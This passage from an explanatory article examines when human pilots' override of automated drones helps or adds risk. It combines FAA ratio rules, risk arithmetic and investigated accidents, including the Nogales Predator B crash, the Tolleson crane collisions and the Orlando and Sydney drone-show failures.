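The whole-fleet figures are the averages per drone multiplied by the number of drones. They show why productivity is a poor guide to a safe ratio. A company that counted only inspected points would prefer 15 drones, even though its pilots would know much less about which drones were in trouble than with five.

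Points per drone may have dropped because the drones started to run out of work, rather than because the pilots were overloaded. The buildings had only 532 points to inspect, and 15 drones covered about 90% of them. Olsen and Goodrich called this shortage of work task saturation and warned that it can make fan-out look lower than it is.

Xu and colleagues had estimated a fan-out of 10.6 before the main trial. They used a version of the formula from Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out*, which relates fan-out to a robot's activity time and interaction time. In the pilot studies for *FleetScape*, a drone needed attention about every 263 seconds, and the average interaction took about 25 seconds. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10.6.

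By the same figures, however, a person supervising 10 drones would be busy 94% of the time, and 15 drones would create more work than anyone could do. The 70% level that Cummings and Mitchell mention comes at about 7 drones, which fits the sharp fall in safety awareness between 5 and 10. Xu and colleagues called 10.6 an upper bound for reliable automation and considered 5 to 10 drones more practical.

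Pilots supervising five drones changed routes to finish the inspection sooner, but with 15 they mostly left the drones alone and responded to alerts. One licensed pilot considered five comfortable and ten a stretch, and would supervise 15 only in a simulator.

With only six pilots, the difference between 0.63 and 0.61 is too small to mean much. The results are also hard to apply to delivery work. Each drone had a navigation failure in about two out of five sessions on average, far more often than a delivery fleet should. Delivery pilots might therefore manage more than ten drones on an ordinary day, but they would also be more likely to get bored, which the trial could not test in seven-minute sessions of constant alerts. The trial measured what the pilots knew and how much their fleets inspected, but not how many endangered drones they saved.

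Two of the pilots suggested organising the drones into groups, so that they could monitor and command a whole group at once. Military swarms use a similar idea, and DARPA, the US military's research agency, has run trials in which one person directs many vehicles. Grosvenor and colleagues, who work for the software company MSBAI, claim that their system coordinates simulated teams of 200 aircraft. Results like these can show that one order can move many aircraft, but a delivery pilot also has to find the one drone that is failing and give it an order that would be wrong for the rest.

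### What a permitted ratio proves

In the United States, § 107.35 of the FAA's rules for small drones prohibits anyone from flying, acting as remote pilot in command of, or serving as visual observer for more than one drone at a time. Tempest Droneworx, a drone-technology company, explains in a report hosted by the FAA that a company needs a waiver to exceed this limit.

Wing has such a waiver, while UPS planned to start with one drone per pilot. A waiver sets how many drones a pilot may supervise, but the actual number can change from hour to hour with demand and staffing. To compare Wing and Zipline properly, we would need the limits in their current approvals and records of how many drones each pilot had in the air.

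Amazon proposed up to 20 MK27-2 drones per pilot in its application for approval of the aircraft's design. The MK27-2 was too heavy to fall under Part 107, so that rule's limit of one drone per pilot did not apply. Even with the design approved, Amazon would have needed separate approval to operate at that ratio.

Commenters on the FAA's plans disagreed about the ratio. ALPA and four individuals questioned whether 20 to 1 was safe, and ALPA wanted the FAA to wait for more studies of whether one pilot could manage several drones before setting any criteria. The Small UAV Coalition, an industry group, wanted criteria for even higher ratios. The FAA replied that Amazon had to pass tests at the highest ratio it proposed.

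Testing the whole system this way is sensible, and in some ways demanding, because Amazon had to include the worst combinations of conditions such as wind, weather and the number of drones per pilot. But the FAA did not require a simulated failure, such as a loss of satellite navigation, to affect more than one drone at once. Amazon also had to show that a pilot could end or re-route a flight, but the FAA did not require 20 drones to be in the air at the time.

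A company whose drones landed themselves safely after every simulated failure could pass those failure tests at 20 drones per pilot, even if the pilot did nothing. That would be a good reason to allow the ratio, because the drones would rarely need rescuing, but it would not show that the pilot could rescue them. The company should therefore not also count the pilot as a second layer of protection for all 20 drones.

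## When does human intervention add risk?

A pilot can endanger a safe flight by intervening, whereas one who is too late or too busy to help leaves the drone no worse off than if nobody had been watching. The earlier risk formula accounts for this danger with *f*, the rate of unneeded or wrong interventions, and *q*, the chance that one causes harm. Public data on either is hard to find for delivery drones, so most of the evidence comes from simulations and from accidents involving other kinds of uncrewed aircraft.

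### Commands that make things worse

When an MK30 turns to avoid a small plane, the turn may look like a navigation fault on the pilot's map. If the pilot orders the drone to stop, it will hover close to the plane's path, even though five more seconds of flight might have taken it clear. Engineers could prevent this by having the avoidance system override the pilot's commands until the plane has passed, but then the pilot couldn't intervene if the system was reacting to something that wasn't there.

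An emergency landing is probably the riskiest command a pilot can typically give, because a pilot watching a map may not know what is under the drone. A drone at 58 knots covers about 300 metres in ten seconds, so ordering the landing ten seconds too early might put it on a busy road instead of in a field.

Pilots can also lose track of what the drone is doing. The effect of a command like Reverse Course depends on which way the drone is flying. A pilot who has forgotten that a drone is already flying home could, if the software allows it, use this command to send it back towards the storm it was leaving.

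Some harmful commands are accidental. In August 2006, a contractor on a training flight in Nevada pressed the wrong switch while raising the landing gear of a Predator, a military drone, and shut off its engine. The drone crashed, causing more than $1.4 million of damage, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Predator accident report released*. Even with only a few commands to choose from, a hurried pilot can press Land instead of Hold.

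### A change of console near Nogales

A similar aircraft had crashed in Arizona a few months earlier, after its pilot moved control from one console to another. It was a Predator B with a 66-foot wingspan, flying a border patrol rather than a delivery. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Brief of Accident* (2007) reconstructs the critical two minutes almost second by second.

The pilot worked for the manufacturer, General Atomics, which flew the aircraft for US Customs and Border Protection. His ground station had two nearly identical consoles. He flew from one, while a Border Patrol agent worked the camera from the other. Each had a lever whose function depended on which console was flying the aircraft. On that console, the forward position supplied fuel to the engine and the middle position cut it off. On the camera console, the lever adjusted the camera's iris and usually sat in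 the middle.

In the early hours of 25 April 2006, the pilot's lower screen went blank and came back with frozen data. He decided to switch control to the camera console, which the system allowed. The checklist required him to match the levers first and to have a pilot in each seat, but he was in a hurry and did not use it. At 3:32:57 a.m. control passed to the camera console with its lever still in the middle, and the engine's fuel valve closed.

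An engine warning appeared four seconds later. The display mixed it with other highlighted warnings in no order of priority, and every fault had the same alarm tone. A technician heard the alarm but thought the aircraft had lost its satellite link. The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why, and concluded that the second console had frozen too.

The crew then switched off the ground station's radio link to start the aircraft's lost-link procedure, in which it would fly a preset course until they could reconnect. With no engine power, it kept descending until the terrain blocked radio contact. It had also shut down its backup satellite link and its transponder to save battery power, so the crew had no other way to command it and air traffic controllers could not see its altitude. It glided out of its reserved airspace and hit the ground within 100 yards of a house,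 about 17 minutes after the change of console. Nobody on the ground was hurt.

The second console had been working all along. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the problem quickly. He had about two minutes between the engine warning and the loss of all data from the aircraft. He had phoned his former instructor for help. The instructor arrived shortly after the crew cut the link and saw that the controls were in the wrong positions.

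The NTSB blamed the skipped checklist and the absence of an instructor, whom the customs agency had required to be in the room when this pilot flew. He had 519 hours on an earlier Predator, which had no such lever to match, but only 27 on the Predator B, and his training had not covered handovers in flight. The equipment was also at fault. A log recorded 16 console lockups in less than five months, and in 2004 a Coast Guard crew had accidentally shut down the engine of a very similar aircraft in the same way, though they restarted it. Because two crews made the same mistake with the same lever, its design probably deserves much of the blame.

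The pilot had reason to intervene, but he did it badly. Cutting the link before changing consoles would have been safer, because the aircraft had flown its lost-link course several times before and would probably have done so again with its engine running.

Transferring a delivery drone from one control station to another can add risk. UPS planned to transfer a drone to a backup station if the control software on the ground failed, and pilots who share a fleet might transfer drones many times in a shift. If the new station still held an old setting, such as a route the company had since closed, it could send the drone a command that nobody intended.

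### Giving control back to the software

After most overrides, control returns to the automation, and this handover can also cause accidents. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) found this in simulations at Cranfield University, described in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*.

Researchers have studied navigation software that receives patchy information about nearby traffic and compensates by keeping a running summary of what it has observed. The software keeps updating this summary during a human override, but from a flight path it did not choose. When it regains control, it may have a poorer picture of the traffic than if it had been flying all along.

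Each simulated drone had to cross a 20-metre square among ten other moving aircraft. The researchers ran every flight twice from identical starting conditions, once without interruption and once with an override of one or two seconds. They excluded pairs with a collision during the override or in the second and a half after it, so they would not blame the software when a supervisor handed back control just before a crash.

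In 15% of the pairs, the interrupted drone later collided but the uninterrupted one did not. In 23%, the interrupted drone failed to complete a mission that the other completed. These figures do not measure the net effect of an override, because they leave out flights that would have failed without one but succeeded with it.

Conrad and colleagues found better evidence that the drone's memory was partly responsible when they copied the memory of an interrupted drone into its uninterrupted twin. The collision rate rose by 4.6%, even though the twin's position was unchanged. In another test, one long override did more damage than several short ones. A single two-second override turned success into failure in 48% of pairs, compared with about 30% for four half-second overrides.

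Wiping the memory when the software regained control made collisions more common, because it also erased useful information. Telling the software whenever somebody else was in control helped, and the best design that did so reduced collisions after the override by 74% and mission failures by 69%. A human operator also interrupted 40 flights with each design. About 65% of the flight pairs turned from success to failure with the ordinary software, compared with 21% to 25% with the new designs. But the operator had been told to intervene once in every flight, so the 65% figure is weak evidence of what happens when pilots intervene only when they see a problem.

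The simulated drones moved at walking pace on a flat plane, and only one person took part. The problem should also not affect software that works out each avoidance manoeuvre from current traffic alone. A drone like the UPS M2, which follows a fixed line, probably has little stored information to lose. Still, a company that records only what happens during an override could miss some of the harm and underestimate *q*.

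### A kill switch that did nothing

The Alauda Airspeeder was a 95-kilogram, four-rotor prototype for a racing aircraft, so it was not a delivery drone either. Its maker demonstrated it to about 200 guests at Goodwood Aerodrome in West Sussex on 4 July 2019. The pilot flew it with a hand-held controller, and a colleague beside him had a kill switch that was supposed to stop the motors.

The AAIB's *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021) describes an aircraft that stopped responding to its pilot about 65 seconds after takeoff. He told his colleague, who tried the kill switch, but it had no effect. When the aircraft lost the signal, it automatically levelled itself and kept the throttle where it was. Because it had been climbing, it kept climbing for more than four minutes, to about 8,000 feet, and entered airspace where planes wait to land at Gatwick Airport. When its battery ran down, it fell into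 a field 40 metres from occupied houses, injuring nobody.

Investigators could not establish why the pilot lost control, but they found several weaknesses in the kill switch, according to the AAIB's *Final Report UAV vicinity Goodwood West Sussex UK 4 july 2019* (2021). To use it, the pilot's colleague had to type a command into a laptop with a bare transmitter hanging from it on a USB cable. The radio link was one-way, so the crew could not know that it had failed until they needed it. The part on the aircraft would have stopped working if any one of its tangled jumper wires failed, and the motors kept running if the switch lost power.

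The crew had used the kill switch successfully on the ground before takeoff. The day before, they had checked the radio signal at the edges of the flying area, but only for the flight controls, so they did not know whether the kill switch would work at the far end of the runway. After the crash, the AAIB found that a relay and a power lead had come off the circuit board. With both parts reattached, the switch worked every time, but the test could not show whether they had come off in the air or on impact.

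Even a working switch might not have protected the guests. The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) had limited the aircraft to a height of 20 metres and a speed of 11 metres a second. If the crew stopped the motors at those limits, it would travel 22 metres before hitting the ground. The AAIB calculated that the crew would have 2.1 seconds to act to bring the aircraft down within the 45-metre safety zone. During the display, it reached 25 metres a second. At that speed, it would travel 50 metres while falling from a height of 20 metres. If it had left the display area towards the guests at that speed and height, stopping the motors immediately would not have kept it inside the zone.

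The kill switch added risk mainly because people relied on it. The CAA knew that the aircraft had few backup systems and could not return home by itself, but it assumed when setting limits that the crew could always bring the aircraft down. It did not inspect the aircraft before giving permission. The CAA would probably not have allowed the flight so close to a crowd without a kill switch.

Suppose an operator can fly over empty fields with an accident risk of 1 in a million per flight. It would rather fly over a village, where the risk without a stop command is 10 in a million. If the regulator believes that the stop command prevents 95% of those accidents, the village looks safer than the fields, at 0.5 in a million. If the command actually prevents only half of them, the risk is 5 in a million, five times the risk over the fields.

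Delivery drones are generally much better equipped than the Airspeeder, which had no satellite navigation and, the AAIB found, was not built to any recognisable standard. The FAA also required Amazon to show by test that the MK27-2's pilot could end a flight. But a test shows only that the command worked at the time, and a rarely used command can fail without anyone noticing.

### When better automation tips the balance

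In the earlier example, the automation missed a hazard on 10 flights in a million, and override reduced the risk to 8 in a million. Suppose better software cuts missed hazards to 1 in a million, while pilots still rescue 30% of endangered flights, intervene wrongly on 1 flight in 10,000, and cause harm in 1% of those wrong interventions. Flights that pilots fail to rescue contribute 0.7 in a million, and pilots' mistakes add 1 in a million. Override therefore raises the total risk from 1 in a million to 1.7 in a million.

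At 6,000 flights a day, these pilots would prevent about two accidents every three years and cause about two every year. With the same values of *p*, *f* and *q*, override causes more accidents than it prevents once missed hazards occur on fewer than about 1 in 300,000 flights.

The result depends on nothing else improving along with the software. The table shows some alternatives, all with missed hazards at 1 in a million.

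| What else changes | Risk with override, per million flights |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.7 |
| Wrong interventions fall to 1 in 100,000 flights | 0.8 |
| Only 0.1% of wrong interventions cause harm | 0.8 |
| Wrong interventions fall to 1 in 100,000, but pilots rescue only 10% of endangered flights | 1.0 |

Better software might well reduce wrong interventions, because pilots would see less odd behavior and have fewer reasons to step in. But if pilots mostly intervene in response to false alarms, the rate of wrong interventions will not fall until the alarms improve. The rescue rate could also drop, since the remaining hazards are likely to be harder to handle.

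The risk from a wrong intervention also depends on the type of command. Suppose 90% of wrong interventions are holds or recalls, which cause harm 0.1% of the time, and 10% are emergency landings, which cause harm 9% of the time. About 1% of wrong interventions would then cause harm, as in the example, but landings would account for roughly nine-tenths of those cases. The company could remove most of the added risk by preventing unnecessary landings, while still letting its pilots hold or recall a drone.

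The formula also leaves out how serious each harm is and the value of a fleet-wide stop. If most mistaken interventions did only minor damage, override could be worth keeping even at 1.7 in a million.

### When should control pass?

A pilot can't use these averages to decide whether to take over at a particular moment. *Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) treats that decision as a calculation. In its model, a person and an automated system have the same goal, and only one of them controls the vehicle at a time. Taking over has a downside, such as the effort of switching attention, and the attempt may fail.

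Let *s* be the chance that an attempt to take over succeeds, *c* the cost to the person of trying, and *D* the benefit of having the person in control from then on. Trying is worthwhile if *sD* is at least *c*, or:

**D ≥ c/s**

A person whose attempts succeed half the time therefore needs a benefit at least twice the cost of trying.

The automation can also agree to hand over control, in which case the transfer always succeeds but adds a cost, *a*, on the automation's side. Taking control without this agreement can be the best choice only if *s* is at least *c*/(*c* + *a*). Banik and Hovakimyan set *c* at 0.35 and *a* at 0.2, which gives a threshold of 0.636. If an override is less reliable than that, it is better to leave the automation in control or arrange an agreed handover. The threshold depends entirely on the chosen costs, so it is not a standard for real overrides. If the two costs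 were equal, it would be 0.5.

The researchers also simulated a car keeping to its lane at about 34 miles per hour, with a steering formula in place of a human driver. They set the formula to correct errors more strongly than the automation did. Their switching policy reduced the worst-case penalty, a combined measure of poor lane-keeping and the burden of control and switching, by 18.65% compared with leaving the automation in control throughout. Leaving the simulated human in control throughout reduced it by 17.64%, so switching added very little.

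The model also assumes that a failed takeover leaves the automation flying as before. At Nogales, the attempt to take over stopped the engine. If a failed attempt does damage *L*, the condition becomes:

**sD ≥ c + (1 − s)L**

Suppose an override attempt costs 1 unit and succeeds nine times out of ten. To justify the attempt, the benefit of success must be about 1.1 units if failure does no damage, but about 6.7 units if failure does 50 units of damage. In the second case, the pilot should probably leave the drone alone unless it is in serious trouble.

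## What do the investigated accidents show?

Accident investigations provide real cases for checking calculations about override. Most of the recent public cases involve either Amazon's MK30 delivery drone or drone light shows. Light-show pilots supervise hundreds of automated aircraft at once and, like delivery drone operators, must decide whether to step in.

Five questions help to compare the cases:

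- Did someone have the authority to intervene?
- Did information about the hazard reach that person?
- Was there time to act?
- Would a command have helped?
- Did the person act?

A pilot can prevent an accident only if the answer to every question is yes. The remedy depends on which answer is no. For example, a pilot who never hears about a crane needs better information, and faster reflexes would not help.

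### Two drones and one crane

On the morning of 1 October 2025, two MK30s flew into the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* carries the National Transportation Safety Board's account of the first collision, and NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* covers the second. (NTSB Reports is an independent website that republishes the board's records.) Together they give this timeline:

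| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:30 | A mobile crane arrives at a work site 1.25 miles from Amazon's depot |
| About 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew does its morning rooftop scan and finds no obstructions |
| 07:30–08:00 | Workers raise the crane |
| 09:24:40 | The first drone activates |
| 09:40:10 | The second drone activates |
| 09:41:27 | The second drone begins what appear to be flight checks |
| 09:47:10 | The first drone begins similar checks |
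| 09:47:24 | The first drone climbs and leaves the depot, heading north |
| 09:48:08 | The first drone turns east |
| 09:49:03 | The first drone's data stop, about 200 feet above the ground and 150 feet west of the crane |
| 09:56:25 | The second drone leaves the depot, heading north |
| 09:57:30 | The second drone turns east |
| 09:58:04 | The second drone begins to descend from about 200 feet |
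| 09:58:08 | Amazon loses contact with the second drone at about 60 feet, 160 feet east of the crane |

Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane* points out that the crane was already at the site during the morning scan, but workers had not yet raised it. Amazon's crews scanned twice a day, in the morning and around midday, so a crane raised just after the first scan could block a route for four or five hours before the next one.

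The crane had stood there for about two hours before the first drone hit it. That was plenty of time to suspend the route, but nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that anyone had told Amazon about the crane. A pilot who knew about it could have prevented the collision without any special skill. Otherwise, the pilot depended on the drone's sensors or on spotting the boom in whatever the control station displayed.

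Neither account explains why the sensors did not prevent the collisions. Amazon told CNN that its internal review had found no problem with the drones or their supporting technology. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, thought that two crashes into the same obstacle within minutes pointed to a systemic problem, according to FLYING. Both statements could be true if the drones worked as designed but the design did not reliably keep them away from a crane.

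DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025) made a similar criticism. Amazon restarted deliveries two days after the crashes and promised closer visual inspections, which DroneXL took as a tacit admission that the MK30 could not reliably avoid such obstacles by itself.

The heights are also puzzling. The planned route was about 200 feet above the ground. The crane operator estimated that the crane reached about 197 feet, but that the drones hit it at 150 to 165 feet. His estimates may be wrong, or the first drone may have dropped after its last recorded position, which was only about a second and a half from the crane at normal cruising speed.

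### Seven minutes to stop the second drone

The second collision is a better test of override because the first had already happened. When the first drone's data stopped, the second drone was still at the depot and stayed there for another 7 minutes and 22 seconds. A pilot or supervisor would have prevented the crash by keeping it on the ground, which required no steering and allowed time for even a slow decision.

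It is much less clear whether the right person knew enough to make that decision. A drone that stops transmitting may have crashed, but it may also have lost its link and be landing by itself. A cautious supervisor could delay the next flight in the same direction without knowing which had happened or that there was a crane. But neither account on NTSB Reports mentions the remote pilot. They don't indicate what the pilot's screen showed, whether one person was supervising both drones, or whether anyone tried to stop the second. The copies from August 2026 have the status "factual report" and give no probable cause, so it would be unfair to conclude that a pilot ignored an obvious warning.

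The crane operator felt the impact of the first collision at 09:49, stopped work and was examining the damage when the second drone arrived. If he had been able to reach Amazon's control room within five minutes, the second drone would still have been at the depot. In its account, the NTSB does not say whether he tried to call anyone.

There was no similar opportunity in the last moments of the second flight. The drone descended about 145 feet in four seconds, a vertical speed of roughly 25 miles per hour. FLYING noted that the descent might have begun before or after the impact. The drone was flying east and its last recorded position was east of the crane, so it may already have hit the crane and been falling. But the boom extended sideways, so the position does not show whether the descent began before or after the impact.

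The drones' batteries broke loose and caught fire. The NTSB recorded no injuries, although a police sergeant said one person was treated for smoke inhalation (The Washington Times, 2025).

### A pilot who let the show continue

On 21 December 2024, the drone-show company Sky Elements launched a holiday display over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida. Some of the drones, which weighed about two pounds each, collided soon after takeoff and fell. One hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest, and he needed open-heart surgery.

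On 15 September 2026, the NTSB published its final report on the drone show crash at Lake Eola in Orlando. According to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026), the pilot had flown about 300 shows in three years and lost control of 43 drones during that show. He then let the rest of the show continue.

The important mistakes all came before takeoff. WDBO's *NTSB* (2026) summarises the investigators' findings:

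- The centre of the show in the software was about 5 metres from where it should have been, so the software assigned drones to the wrong flight paths.
- The show's heading was wrong by about 7 degrees. The misalignment moved the display about 18 metres (59 feet) closer to the spectators.
- When the crew adjusted the show's centre, only 498 of the 500 drones received the new position.
- The company had reduced its geofence buffer from 5 metres to 1 metre twelve days earlier, but the pilot had not updated the laptop.

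The crew was also short of time. About five drones failed to accept their launch data, and the crew did not have all 500 on the network until about five minutes before the show. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, the crew then restarted the whole fleet. Afterwards all but two drones had a green status, and the crew removed those two. But the crew could not tell from the status indicators that the show was in the wrong place, or that the file containing the final flight paths had never been sent.

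This resembles an omission error because the pilot could have found the wrong settings by checking them, but 498 green indicators may have falsely reassured him. Sky Elements also had no formal process for a second person to verify the settings. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to position the show's centre over the launch site.

Once the drones were in the air, there was very little time to protect the boy. The drone that hit him flew for less than a minute, climbing to about 138 feet and hovering briefly before it came down. An object dropped from that height would take about three seconds to land. The drone reached 66 miles per hour before it crossed the geofence, and its last recorded speed was about 45 miles per hour. An ordinary command to hold or return probably would not have worked, because the drone was already out of control.

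A slightly earlier command might have prevented some of the collisions, if the pilot had recognised the danger and could have stopped the fleet quickly. The preliminary report notes that the layers of drones rose unevenly at liftoff, and that the collisions came only after the drones lit up and began moving into their first picture. The report does not state when the pilot noticed the uneven layers.

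He let the remaining drones, about 450, continue the show. He watched them directly and checked their telemetry, the data they sent to the ground station. He concluded that letting them finish was safest for the audience and the aircraft because of the steps needed to pause the show, the difficulty of recovering drones in mid-air and the drones' flight paths. All of them completed the show and landed safely.

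Nobody knows what would have happened if he had paused the show, so that outcome does not prove he was right. He had a specific reason to think stopping could cause further accidents. By the inequality in the previous section, an intervention that could do serious damage if it went wrong is justified only if its expected benefit is large.

However, the whole display was still 59 feet too close to the spectators. Investigators worked this out later, and the pilot apparently did not know it when he decided. His reasoning may have been sensible, but knowing the distance would have given him a much stronger reason to stop, because any further failures would have happened nearer to the crowd.

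He later told investigators that "maybe another 5–10 minutes of pushback" and one more run through his checklist would have made the difference, according to FOX 35 Orlando. This is probably the accident's best lesson about override. He had the authority to delay the show, and a delay would have put nobody at risk.

### A stop command over Sydney Harbour

On 25 May 2026, 89 drones dropped out of a show of up to 1,000 drones at Sydney's Vivid festival. The operator, SkyMagic, blamed an unexpected change in radio conditions after takeoff that made the drones' positions less accurate, according to Bored Panda's *Sydney Drone Show Disaster Caught On Video*. The affected drones began automatic emergency landings, and many came down in the harbour.

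SkyMagic's pilots then ordered the whole fleet to stop. The drones hovered while the crew assessed the problem, and the crew later sent the unaffected ones home. A witness quoted in *Drone Shows Look Simple. They Are Not* (Tomlin, 2026) thought the drones hovered for about five minutes. Some of the falling drones hit a marina, but there were no reports of injuries.

This may have been a successful override of roughly 900 drones. But the description comes from the company, and Australia's transport safety investigators were still gathering information at the time. The unaffected drones might also have finished the show safely without a command, as unaffected drones did in Orlando.

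The comparison shows that an override's usefulness depends heavily on what the command does. In Sydney, one order apparently held every working drone in place and gave the crew time to think. The Orlando pilot, however, expected pausing to take several steps and create problems of its own. A stop command is worth using much more often if the drones can obey it without getting in each other's way. Even then, the drones cannot hold for long, because a show of up to 12 minutes does not require batteries with hours of spare power.

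### Amazon's test crashes

In December 2024, two MK30 drones crashed at Amazon's test range in Pendleton, Oregon, while the company was testing new software. Incorrect altitude readings caused both crashes, but accounts differ on why the readings were wrong. According to DroneXL, the new software had made the drones' laser sensors more sensitive to rain, and the sensors registered rain as the ground. The drones then shut off their propellers more than 200 feet up. However, FLYING reported that the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day.

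If the propellers did stop at that height, the pilot had less than four seconds before the drone hit the ground. A command to land would have been useless, and the pilot would have been very unlikely to restart six motors in time. The pilot's display might also have shown the same false altitude that caused the software's error, although this is not in either account.

As in Tolleson, two drones crashed with apparently the same problem. Stopping the tests after the first crash could have saved the second drone if it was still on the ground and somebody had time to learn what had happened. The published accounts do not give the time between the crashes.

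A third MK30 crashed at Pendleton on 21 February 2025, during a test of its automatic "safe contingent landing." According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, Amazon staff made the test deliberately difficult by putting a cart in the delivery area and flying another drone overhead while the MK30 hovered above the cart. The MK30 detected the other drone and descended, but hit the cart on the way down.

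The drone came to rest on the ground beside the cart. It then took off again without a command, swung from side to side and crashed. This second takeoff could have injured anyone who had gone to collect it.

The pilot might have been able to prevent the second crash by cutting the motors during the pause on the ground. But the NTSB's report does not state how long the pause lasted, whether he had a command to cut the motors, or whether he tried to use it. The board blamed the aircraft's failure to stay clear of an obstacle. Its findings also include "Aircraft control - Pilot" under personnel issues, but the report does not explain what the pilot should have done differently.

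These were test flights, so the pilots had more reason to expect trouble than someone supervising ordinary deliveries. Even so, the public accounts include no case in which a pilot intervened successfully.

### Wires above the garden

On 18 November 2025, an Amazon MK30 drone clipped a thin internet cable in Waco, Texas, as it climbed away from a delivery. The drone made an automatic contingent landing, and Amazon reported the incident to the FAA, according to FOX Business' *Amazon investigated by FAA after delivery drone strikes internet cable* (2025). Video appeared to show the drone getting tangled and then coming down slowly. Its propellers had some damage, but nobody was hurt.

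A year later, an MK30 hit a fibre-optic cable after making a delivery to a house in Huntington Woods, Michigan. It lost a propeller and crashed onto the garage next door. This time the customer, Jim Brennan, saw the problem coming. He told WXYZ, in remarks carried by CNN, that he realised the drone was under a wire and thought, "It's going to come up under that wire."

Brennan had the information but no way to command the drone. The remote pilot, who may have been many miles away, presumably had authority to intervene, but there is no public account of whether the pilot could see the cable or had a live picture of the garden at all.

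Even with a direct line to the pilot, a warning might not have arrived in time. If the cable was 20 feet above the ground and the drone climbed from its 13-foot delivery height at 2 metres a second, it would have reached the cable in about one second, so the warning would have had to come while the drone was still hovering.

The pilot would also have needed the right command, and a menu of simple commands might not have included one. A hold command would have kept the drone below the cable, but only until it resumed its climb or ran low on power. To get away safely, the drone had to either move sideways before climbing or land in the garden, where it could have endangered anyone standing there.

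Both drones hit cables while climbing after their deliveries. Amazon told CNN that the MK30's sensors help it avoid obstacles that satellite images miss, such as clotheslines. The accidents suggest that the drones still have trouble detecting thin overhead cables, although two known cases are too few to estimate how often this happens.

An investigation of the Michigan crash may reveal more, but Michigan Public's *After drone crash-lands on Metro Detroit rooftop, federal regulators are gathering information* reported that the NTSB had not yet decided whether to open a formal one.

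### Comparing the cases

In the table, "presumably" means that a remote pilot would normally have been responsible for the flight, but that the public accounts do not describe what the pilot could do.

| Case | Authority? | Information? | Time? | Would a command have helped? | Did they act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolleson, first drone | Presumably | No sign that anyone reported the crane | About two hours, with a report | Yes | Unknown |
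| Tolleson, second drone | Presumably | Unknown | More than seven minutes before departure | Yes | Unknown, but the drone departed |
| Orlando, drones that fell | Yes | Available before launch, but missed | Before launch, yes; once falling, about three seconds | Before launch, yes; once falling, probably not | No |
| Orlando, remaining drones | Yes | Partly | Yes | Unknown | The pilot chose to continue |
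| Sydney | Yes | Yes, according to the operator | Yes | Probably | Yes: stop, then return |
| Pendleton, December 2024 | Presumably | Unknown | Probably not, once the propellers stopped | Unknown | Unknown |
| Pendleton, February 2025 | Presumably | Unknown | Unknown | Possibly, while the drone was on the ground | Unknown |
| Waco | Presumably | Unknown | Unknown | Possibly, before the climb | Unknown |
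| Huntington Woods | Presumably | The customer knew; the pilot's view is unknown | Very little | Possibly, before the climb | Unknown |

The answer in the last column is unknown for every Amazon accident. For Tolleson, the NTSB published the drones' movements to the second but nothing about the person supervising them. After the Predator B crash near Nogales, investigators reconstructed both the aircraft's flight and the pilot's decisions. One reason may be that the newer accidents received smaller investigations. The NTSB did not travel to the scene of the Orlando accident or the February crash in Pendleton.

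Without that information, we can judge from the Amazon cases whether an override could have worked, but not whether a pilot missed the chance. An override had a very good chance of working on the second Tolleson flight and almost none for the drones that fell. In Orlando, as in West Bridgford, the pilot had the best opportunity before takeoff, when he could have found the fault and delayed the flight.

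The table is also a poor sample of delivery accidents. Two of the events were light shows, and two of the Amazon rows come from test flights. All the delivery drones were Amazon's, which doesn't mean that its competitors' drones are safer.

### Why successful rescues are hard to count

The table leaves out most successful overrides, because when a pilot prevents an accident, there is usually no accident to investigate. The few rescues it lists therefore don't show that human override rarely works. If a supervisor in Tolleson had kept the second drone at the depot, the NTSB would have had one damaged drone to examine, and its report might not have mentioned the decision that saved the other.

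Even some collisions are not investigated. The cable strike in Waco left a damaged drone in somebody's garden. The NTSB called it a "non-action event" and declined to investigate, according to FLYING. It is therefore very unlikely to investigate a drone that hovered for 30 seconds and then continued its delivery.

News coverage has the same bias. The public heard about Sydney's stop command because 89 drones had fallen in front of a crowd. If the crew had stopped the show before any fell, the command might have attracted little attention outside the festival.

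Accidents caused by human override are much more likely to be recorded than accidents it prevents. For example, the AAIB investigated a Phoenix Wings Orca drone that lost power in flight because of a software bug and a safety pilot's controller that was still set to "disarm". The drone fell 60 metres with its parachute disabled. If a safety pilot had used the same controller to prevent a crash, there might be no public record of it.

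An accident count therefore cannot give the pilot's rescue rate. The table shows three imaginary fleets, each with five accidents per million flights.

| | Flights endangered by missed hazards | Flights rescued | Accidents caused by override | Total accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet A | 50 | 45 | 0 | 5 |
| Fleet B | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Fleet C | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

In fleet A, override prevents nine out of ten accidents. In fleet B it prevents half, and in fleet C it makes flying slightly more dangerous. A regulator who saw only the accident totals could not tell the fleets apart. In the earlier formula, the total gives the value of *h*(1 − *p*) + *fq*, but not the individual values of *h*, *p*, *f* and *q*.

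Operators' records could supply some of the missing information. UPS, for example, must report its pilots' interventions to the FAA. These reports include interventions that end well, so they are a better starting point than accident files. But a company may be reluctant to make them public, since every intervention that really prevented an accident also shows that its automation missed something.

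A count of interventions would not be enough either, because the drones might have avoided some of the hazards by themselves. For each intervention, the company needs to estimate what would have happened without it.

One way to check whether a pilot's command was needed is to replay the flight in a simulator from the moment before the command and leave the command out. The Cranfield researchers made this kind of comparison with simulated flights. A delivery company could do the same with real flights, using its flight logs, but the result would depend on how accurately the simulator reproduced the surroundings. If a pilot stopped a drone in front of a new crane and the simulator's map didn't include the crane, the replayed drone would fly on safely, and the company would wrongly record the stop as unnecessary.

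## What makes an override more likely to work?

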